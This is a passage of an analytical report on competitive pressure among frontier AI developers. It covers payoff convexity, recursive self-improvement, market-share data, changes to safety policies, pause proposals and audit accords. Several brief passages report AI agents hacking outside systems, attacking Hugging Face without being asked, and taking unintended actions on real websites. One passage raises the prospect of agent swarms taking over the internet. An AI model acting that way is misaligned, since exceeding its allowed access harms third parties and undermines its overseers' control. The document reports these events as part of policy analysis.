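This is evidence that convex payoffs lead professionals to take more risk. It also shows that the local shape of the payoff curve matters more than whether the curve is convex overall, since the same curve encouraged some funds to gamble and others to play safe. But the funds were adjusting ordinary financial risk with other people's money, and a bad gamble cost investors some of their savings without destroying the fund industry.

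### Shared danger, few rivals and high stakes

None of these studies includes a disaster that could wipe out every competitor. In the AI-race experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. Suppose instead that any setback made both players lose everything, with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose unsafe would then average 11 points instead of 27, which would make mutual restraint, worth 59, more attractive. But a player whose rival always chose unsafe would earn only about 2 by staying safe, so neither would gain by switching to safe play alone. The experiment may therefore understate how much players could gain from an agreement, though not how hard it is to hold back alone.

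The number of competitors also differs. Fund managers and biologists compete in large fields, where one person's caution hardly changes what the others do. A frontier developer has only a few rivals and can watch them, which makes the two-player experiments more relevant. If developers copy each other as the players did, one company's unsafe choice could spread quickly, but so could visible restraint. The players saw each other's choices after every round, however, while AI companies take longer to learn what their rivals have done.

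The effect of far larger stakes is harder to predict. The prize in the AI-race experiment was £2, and participants could earn a bonus of at most £5. Companies with billions of dollars at risk have more reason to calculate carefully, which could bring their behaviour closer to what theory predicts. Practice has a similar effect, since Kassab and Xie found that players moved closer to equilibrium in the second half of a session. But AI developers cannot replay the race to advanced AI, and a mistake could be permanent.

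## Whether returns to frontier developers are in fact convex

People respond to steep rewards, though less strongly than theory predicts, so it matters how steep the rewards for frontier AI developers are. Returns could be convex because of production, if better AI makes the next improvement easier, or because of demand, if customers pay disproportionately more for the best model. On the available evidence, production may be approaching increasing returns but has not clearly reached them. Customers pay much more for the leading model but switch to another within months.

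### When AI speeds up its own improvement

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage increase in new ideas that follows from a 1 percent increase in existing ones. This elasticity is the exponent *r* in Ord's growth equation.

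At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling efficiency raises the flow of new ideas by 62 percent, so efficiency grows 19 percent more slowly. At 1.3, the flow rises by 146 percent and efficiency grows 23 percent faster. Progress therefore accelerates by itself when the elasticity is above one, but slows when it is below one unless developers keep adding researchers and chips.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found elasticities well below one, because ideas become harder to find. AI adds a second route, since more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then do some of the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

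direct effect of existing ideas + (effect of capability on new ideas × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

where each effect is an elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to estimate how close developers are to a self-sustaining loop. They assume that a 1 percent increase in research inputs eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 percent, because both have roughly tripled every year. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if each index point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

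Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

The inputs are too uncertain to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research inputs have probably grown faster since developers began using coding agents heavily. Both would leave developers further from the threshold. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. With research inputs unchanged, that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, which the reported gains already exceed. Cunningham and colleagues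 also expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is the extra research productivity from an improvement divided by the added difficulty of the next step. Improvements compound if it is above one and fade if it is below one. Fast progress alone is not enough to tell which case applies, because a large budget can produce it without compounding.

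Even when the reproduction number is above one, the time it takes to train and deploy a successor limits how fast improvements compound. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, Burtsev's formula implies that the effect of a small improvement takes at least about 23 months to double. Compounding can also stop when the remaining ideas become too hard to find.

The most direct outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Anthropic has since said that it met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

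Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot use the redacted evidence to estimate the elasticity. A doubling of speed is strong evidence that the feedback exists, but such a doubling could occur on either side of the threshold.

AI research also helps most with well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code whose results a computer can check, from the broad capabilities that customers need. Progress could accelerate in narrow capabilities but not in broad ones. A developer would then have increasing returns in research without its revenue rising as quickly.

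### Whether a lead grows or leaks away

Increasing returns help a leader pull away only if the leader keeps most of its gains. Burtsev shows that when improvements spread between developers, the whole field can accelerate even if no developer could accelerate alone.

Increasing returns do not necessarily lead towards dominance by one developer. In an example with two developers and invented numbers, an improvement worth 1 produces, in each cycle, a further improvement of 0.6 at the developer that made it and 0.5 at its rival. The total rises from 1 to 1.1, so progress compounds, but the gap between the developers' improvements falls from 1 to 0.1. If the developer instead gained 1.05 and its rival only 0.02, returns would still be increasing, and the gap would widen to 1.03, which leads towards dominance.

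In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates such gaps between two economic blocs. One bloc leads in technology, deployment and hardware for 3 to 24 months. After that, the gap depends on how fast technology spreads, how much the leader learns from using AI and how much income it reinvests in hardware.

The blocs converge in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start makes these extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the blocs converge. In 96 percent of the extreme cases, a technology lead directly speeds up the leader's further progress. Nearly all the others result from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

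These shares mostly reflect the assumptions. Sytsma assumes that a technology gap, left to itself, changes at a rate between shrinking 30 percent a year and growing 50 percent a year, with every rate equally likely. The gap therefore widens by itself in five eighths of the simulations, and in this model such a gap never closes. More than half of the remaining simulations converge. The useful result is that a short head start can become permanent if a lead in AI reinforces itself faster than knowledge spreads, and otherwise often fades.

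Even with self-reinforcing technology, the extreme gaps take about ten years on average to develop. Sytsma also finds that a follower is much less likely to stop such a gap once the leader's income is five times its own. The simulations assume both blocs can deploy AI safely, so they don't measure the hazard of racing.

Knowledge probably spreads faster between companies in one country than between rival blocs. Burtsev mentions shared software, published research and a common labour market. Rivals can also train a model to imitate the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation.

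Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread capability further. The best are some months behind the closed frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, reports that it ranked third at release on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

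First place also changes hands quickly. Artificial Analysis put a Google model at the top of its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Three weeks later, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model.

Such changes show that the leading developers are close, but a tiny difference can change their ranking. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* measures the size of leads instead, and finds that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its capability lead halves in roughly 12 to 17 months. That is long enough for a lead to matter throughout a short final stretch such as Gan's 18-month scenario.

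### What customers pay for a better model

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) study prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to most models through one connection. They also use data from business customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

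Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index was associated with a price about 4 percent higher, so the price doubled roughly every 18 points. This is weak evidence of a convex payoff, because they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price, which produces an exponential curve whatever the true shape. The index score alone explained only 10 percent of the variation, and models with the same score could differ in price a hundredfold. They also acknowledge that equal gains on the index may not be equal gains in capability. And a higher price per token does not necessarily mean more profit.

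Part of the premium has little to do with measured capability. Open models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score and similar features, yet closed models kept most of the usage. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August and fell back to 25 percent by December, although the paper's introduction puts it consistently below 30 percent. Customers may be paying for reputation, privacy, support or abilities that benchmarks miss. A developer can keep some of that premium without being ahead on capability.

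Prices for any fixed level of capability have fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's class fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. The average price customers paid stayed fairly stable because they moved to better models.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that this pressure is weakest for flagship models. The price of economy models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. This suggests that customers keep paying for the current best model even as older capabilities become cheap. However, Du defines flagships partly by price, at more than $5 per million input tokens. A flagship that becomes cheap can therefore leave the category, which makes flagship prices look more persistent than they are.

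The premium can also shrink when a cheaper competitor enters the market. In late 2024, models that reason at length before answering cost about 19 times as much as others by Du's measure. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1, and the measured premium vanished. It returned the next quarter, when OpenAI's newer reasoning model cost $10.

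A market heading towards one winner should become more concentrated. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Du reports that this measure fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du's listed data sources cover prices and model characteristics but not sales, so these shares need confirmation.

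More than nine tenths of that fall came before 2025. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that concentration on OpenRouter was fairly stable during 2025, when the largest developer held between 25 and 50 percent of usage and the second held 15 to 30 percent. Several developers have shared the market so far, but it has not kept fragmenting.

### How long the premium lasts

The ranking of the top developers changed more than the concentration of usage did. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led usage on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December existed in February.

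*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks individual model versions, whose capability does not change after release. A typical frontier version loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Its price rarely changes, and customers leave because better models have arrived.

The study also estimates how strongly customers respond to capability. At equal prices, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold, and the frontier advances by slightly more than one standard deviation a year. Together these figures imply a value for a lead in months, which can be compared with the decisiveness that Gan assumed:

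| Lead over a rival model | Ratio of shares implied by OpenRouter data | Ratio of winning chances in Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 17 | 2.5 |

The study's comparison of two capability indices, described earlier, gives a lower estimate, with a year's lead worth about a tenfold increase in sales. On either estimate, these customers respond much more strongly to a lead than Gan assumed. But the OpenRouter figures do not show that Gan's prize should be steeper, because they describe current sales, which a developer can lose to the next good model, while the prize in Gan's contest is lasting.

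By these figures, if the whole frontier moved twice as fast and customers responded to capability as before, a three-month lead would multiply a model's share by 4 instead of 2. Faster progress can therefore make a lead more valuable while it lasts, even if increasing returns never make it last longer.

How much a lead raises a model's share varies greatly by use. The estimates imply that a year's lead multiplies a model's share by about 23 in programming, which accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, and by 1.8 in trivia. A frontier version loses half its share of programming in nine weeks but shows no loss in translation during its first year.

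Demirer and colleagues also find that much of the demand is for models weaker than the best one. In December 2025, nine tenths of tokens went to models with index scores of about 60 or less, while the best model scored above 70. Different developers led in different uses, but the leader in a single use could dominate it. Translation, for example, was nearly as concentrated as a market with two very unequal firms.

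The two studies disagree about who takes a model's customers. Using a demand model, the depreciation study attributes about four fifths of a version's lost share to newer versions from rivals, and between a tenth and a third to the developer's own new versions. Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days after major launches and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash took few visible customers from anyone and seemed to expand the market.

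Part of the difference is timing, since loyal customers may upgrade at once while others move to rivals over several months. The basic demand model also assumes that a new release draws customers from all other models in proportion to their shares. If customers are more loyal than this assumes, a small lead is worth less than the table suggests.

The Azure data give some reason to expect customer loyalty. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90 percent of their usage to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret this pattern as experimentation. Each customer tends to rely mainly on one model, though customers don't all choose the same one.

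The depreciation study's estimates also suggest what a pause would cost. A developer with a typical leading share would lose ground at about 2.1 log points a year if it stopped releasing models. If all the closed developers stopped, the rate would be about 0.5, because open-weight models would continue to improve. Holding these rates constant gives the following losses:

| Length of pause | Share lost if one developer stops | Share lost if all closed developers stop |
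|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | 4% |
| 3 months | 40% | 12% |
| 12 months | 87% | 41% |

The early losses would probably be smaller, since customers take weeks to switch. Even so, a common rule would remove most of the commercial penalty for pausing, and more of it if the rule also covered open-weight developers.

### How well OpenRouter represents the market

Most of this evidence comes from one marketplace, OpenRouter, where customers can switch models by changing a line of code. Demirer and colleagues describe these customers as mainly young companies and app developers. The data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or consumer products such as ChatGPT. Programming also makes up a much larger share of use on OpenRouter than of AI use in general.

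The bias probably differs between the missing groups. Large companies test a model before connecting it to their systems, so they are likely to leave it more slowly. Consumer apps often switch all their users to a new model on release day, so an old version may lose its users even faster. But those users stay with the same company, which matters more for a race between developers than how quickly each version is replaced.

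Revenue from paid models on OpenRouter has also grown unusually fast, roughly tenfold to thirtyfold a year, while OpenAI's total revenue roughly tripled each year and Anthropic's grew about four and a half times. OpenRouter is a good guide to how customers behave when switching is easy, but it probably overstates how much of its total revenue a developer would lose if it fell a few months behind.

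The Azure data provide a partial check because they include established businesses, and they confirm that demand for the most capable models varies by use. However, the data end in June 2025, and they show little about how businesses choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because the widely used models on Azure came mostly from OpenAI.

### Which kind of payoff fits best

In programming and similar work, the most capable model seems to earn a high but short-lived premium. Customers respond strongly to a lead of a few months, but rivals then take back most of the leader's gain. Extra capability brings much less in translation, trivia and other undemanding uses, where a cheap model is often enough. The record so far does not suggest that any developer wins a permanent prize, since the lead has changed repeatedly and several developers have kept substantial market shares.

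In the depreciation study, the revenue a developer gains by moving ahead does not measurably decline within a year, even though its capability lead shrinks and each version quickly becomes obsolete. The developer carries its customers over to its next versions. A lead may therefore leave it with a larger business after rivals have caught up, especially if the added revenue pays for more chips. A year is too short to tell whether this becomes lasting dominance.

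When rivals can win back the premium, a developer that falls behind can recover, which weakens one reason to race. But a developer that paused alone would still suffer substantial losses, as the table shows. The race then resembles a series of contests in which a developer must keep releasing models to hold its place.

None of these studies estimates the curvature of the payoff. The demand model in the depreciation study assumes an S-shaped curve, on which each gain is worth more than the last until an AI model has about half the market, and less after that. The study uses data to estimate how steep the curve is but does not test its shape.

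It is even harder to measure whether profit accelerates with capability, partly because the answer depends on the choice of capability scale. Also, some of the revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from customers who are only now adopting existing models, and that growth might continue during a pause.

This uncertainty affects whether restraint can last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing requires the hazard to exceed the extra profit growth that racing brings. If profits grew in line with the two companies' revenue, all of that growth came from new capability, and pacing halved it, the hazard would have to exceed 55 to 75 percent a year for pacing to hold. If only a third of the growth came from new capability, the threshold would fall to between 18 and 25 percent. These thresholds are not realistic, because the model assumes that growth continues forever, but they show how strongly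 the result depends on the share of growth that comes from new capability rather than adoption.

To estimate the curvature, researchers would need each developer's revenue and profit margins by customer type, and its lead in months at each date. They could then test whether the third month of a lead brings in more than the first without assuming a particular curve. They would also need leads that arise for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a technical fault that delays a release. Demirer and colleagues describe the ideal experiment for measuring substitution, in which a company would give a new model to randomly chosen customers first.

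On the production side, Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and how much of the research AI does. Publishing these figures regularly would show whether the loop is nearing the threshold, though developers may object, as Anthropic did, that such details help their rivals.

### What developers and investors expect

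Developers decide how fast to move based on the returns they expect, which may differ greatly from their returns so far. Cunningham and colleagues note that the leading developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that in 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue minus the cost of running their models was less than the value their existing models lost. For OpenAI, this result depends on including the cost of serving non-paying users.

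According to the same study, a frontier version recovers its training cost only if, a month after launch, it is earning at an annual rate of about $0.3 to $3 billion. Few models could earn that much. Continued investment still makes sense if each version also builds knowledge and a customer base for the next, or if investors expect a much larger payoff later.

Some well-placed people do expect faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 survey, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that a key measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8 percent.

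A small chance of a lasting prize can be worth more to a developer than a reliable but temporary premium. Suppose a three-month lead reliably earns a developer an extra $1 billion before rivals catch up, and also has a 5 percent chance of securing a permanent prize worth $100 billion. That chance is worth $5 billion on average, so most of the incentive to get ahead comes from an event that has never happened. Until it does, market data could show only the temporary premium.

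Share prices offer some evidence about investors' beliefs. Taboga compares market reactions to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both models came close to the frontier. R1 was far cheaper than its rivals, while Kimi K3 cost 29 percent less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests. After R1, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia's shares fell less than 5 percent, but shares in two smaller Chinese AI developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35 and 17 percent.

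Contracts tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5 and 2 percent, respectively, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Taboga suggests that large companies have protection that smaller developers lack, such as established customers, other products and enough computing power to serve demand. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3.

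The small declines could mean investors believe such advantages will let several large developers keep earning good profits. They could also mean investors believe the main payoff depends on future models, which Kimi K3 did not threaten. The contracts for OpenAI and Anthropic traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a small number of trades may set the price, and other news moved markets on the same days. Taboga therefore treats the comparison as descriptive.

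Developers may also misjudge what they would lose by coming second, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study did. A similar survey could ask AI developers and their investors how much revenue they expect to lose by being three months late, and how likely they think it is that the loss would be permanent. Comparing the first answer with sales data would show whether they overestimate the lost revenue. The second answer would show how much of the race depends on the prospect of a permanent lead, which nobody has yet observed.

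## What frontier developers have done under competition

A developer that expects a lead to become permanent has a motive to spend less time on safety. The record for 2025 and 2026 shows some of what developers did, but much less about why. Companies often change a safety practice for several reasons, and nobody can see how the same company would have acted without rivals. The strongest evidence is a company's own statement that competition caused a change, although this can also be a convenient excuse. If a company gives another reason or none, competition may have caused the change or only coincided with it.

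### Safety effort and release pace

Few claims about safety testing include numbers. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned second-hand reports, not figures from OpenAI, that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition may have led OpenAI to test less carefully, but automation may also have made the tests faster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated that month, requires automated tests for every covered model. Slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model, follows if an internal safety group requests it.

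In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum time between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company said the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones. These intervals are reliably documented, but they don't show whether total testing rose or fell.

Fast development can also undermine tests that a developer completes. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Competition is a plausible cause of this problem to the extent that it determines how quickly new models appear.

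The release pace is easier to measure. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Releasing models this often is a plausible response to a market in which a typical frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks. The pace does not establish that Google tested each model less, since a minor update may need less testing than a new generation.

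Spending on safety would be more informative, but the companies say little about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI, without giving a number. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, suggests that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. Such a figure would let outsiders see whether safety work keeps up as the company grows.

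*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Pressure to release products is a plausible explanation, but the executives may also have misjudged the danger. The same month, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White, 2026) reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. White gives no reason for the decision, so any link with competition is speculative.

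Other decisions were more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold that required them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations in October 2026, after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Google initially opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, even though the model led the Artificial Analysis index. Holding back the top-ranked model has a commercial cost, but Google may have done so because it lacked computing capacity or wanted to test demand, rather than out of caution.

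OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. Basu reports that Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". This may have reduced pressure from investors, but it did not delay a model. OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, and it launched a range of new products on 29 September.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

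To invoke the clause, OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. Its reasoning concerns danger rather than lost sales: its safeguards prevent less harm once a rival's unprotected model is available.

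In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two equal teams keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions. Two developers with OpenAI's clause could not undercut each other, because it requires each to stay above its rival's safety level. A careless third developer could still lead both to weaken their safeguards. If the safety levels were 10, 10 and 4 on some scale, the two careful developers could each drop to just above 4, provided they judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

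Rivals also influence OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The conditions for using the clause do not apply to this judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival was careless, without announcing it publicly.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether models could spread disinformation. OpenAI attributed the testing decision to a different view of risk, not to competition. It said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society.

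Anthropic had a similar escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic extended this in the second version, from October 2024, to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened. Anthropic's best-known pledge was therefore already conditional when the company withdrew it.

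### Why Anthropic withdrew its pause

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied it would pause if necessary. In February 2026 it replaced the promise with a set of measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did and a more demanding set it recommended for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing the pledge. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had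 not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge in anticipation of a damaging pause.

Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards the old policy would have required might have been impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

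The promises to delay that Anthropic retained suggest how much competition mattered. If it is clearly ahead and about to build a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. These are the cases in which delaying would lose it the least ground to careless rivals. If infeasible safeguards or ambiguous tests had been the only problem, it would have had less reason to make its promises depend on its competitors.

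Anthropic's new promises do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In many of the models described earlier, the temptation to cut safety is strongest in such a race. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Its promises about competitors resemble a conditional pledge, but they depend on evidence about companies that have reason to keep their best models secret.

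Critics objected both to the decision and to how Anthropic had described the earlier promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises deserve trust. Williams and Freund accept that the old promise was conditional, but say Anthropic let people believe it was binding. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation.

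Williams and Freund's overall judgement is still fairly positive. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised a list of safety goals and a public assessment of its risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would not follow. The weakness of this defence is that Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

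Anthropic later softened the change slightly, saying in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that its promises about competitors do not cover. It kept those promises but did not restore the general commitment to pause.

Some smaller revisions are harder to explain. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It said the threats in question did not justify that protection. Given the timing, cost or a release schedule could plausibly have contributed too, but Anthropic did not mention competition.

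In February 2026, Anthropic removed a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and kept one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In July, it specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the remaining threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic attributed the July revision to the difficulty of defining the threshold. Such revisions make it hard to compare what a company promised with what it later did.

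### The call to slow down

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research institute said in a June 2026 essay that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In August, OpenAI's safety page featured a publication on pacing model development, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company web pages.

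In September, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

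These are reasons to fear the technology itself, though he added that commercial competition could make the risks worse. In 2023 he saw little value in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
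2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei did not promise the company would slow down alone. He described pacing as taking enough time for safety, not halting training.

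Rivals responded quickly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI supported the call to slow down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but parts of the plan needed more thought, White reports. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported independent evaluators but stressed that AI's benefits need to spread faster. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down.

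Concern about safety could explain this agreement, but so could self-interest. By the depreciation study's estimates, a developer that pauses loses far less market share if its rivals pause too. A joint slowdown could also protect today's leaders from newer companies. Slowing down without a guarantee that others would follow would be better evidence of concern about safety, but none of the responses included a promise to do so.

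### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have a separate internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

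The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

The accord could improve safety work, but it does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, developers without such a limit respond to becoming safer by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. Competition with China may explain the omission, since ABC News notes that the White House does not want the United States to lose its lead. Trump's general opposition to new AI rules may be another reason.

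Developers have gone further in carrying out their promises to embed independent evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

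In November, METR said that Anthropic, one of the companies that host its evaluators, had understated in its August risk report how much AI progress was accelerating. This suggests that the evaluators are more than a public-relations measure, but not that they can sustain a conditional pledge, which holds only if rivals learn soon enough that a developer has sped up. An evaluator may learn this at once, but redactions and delays can keep it from rivals. Evaluators would need permission to tell rivals whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, even if the details stayed secret.

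OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's offer, which also shows that rivalry can raise safety standards. Amodei has long called this a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. In both cases, the companies copied a measure that did not require them to give up a lead. They would have to sacrifice far more to match a promise to slow down.

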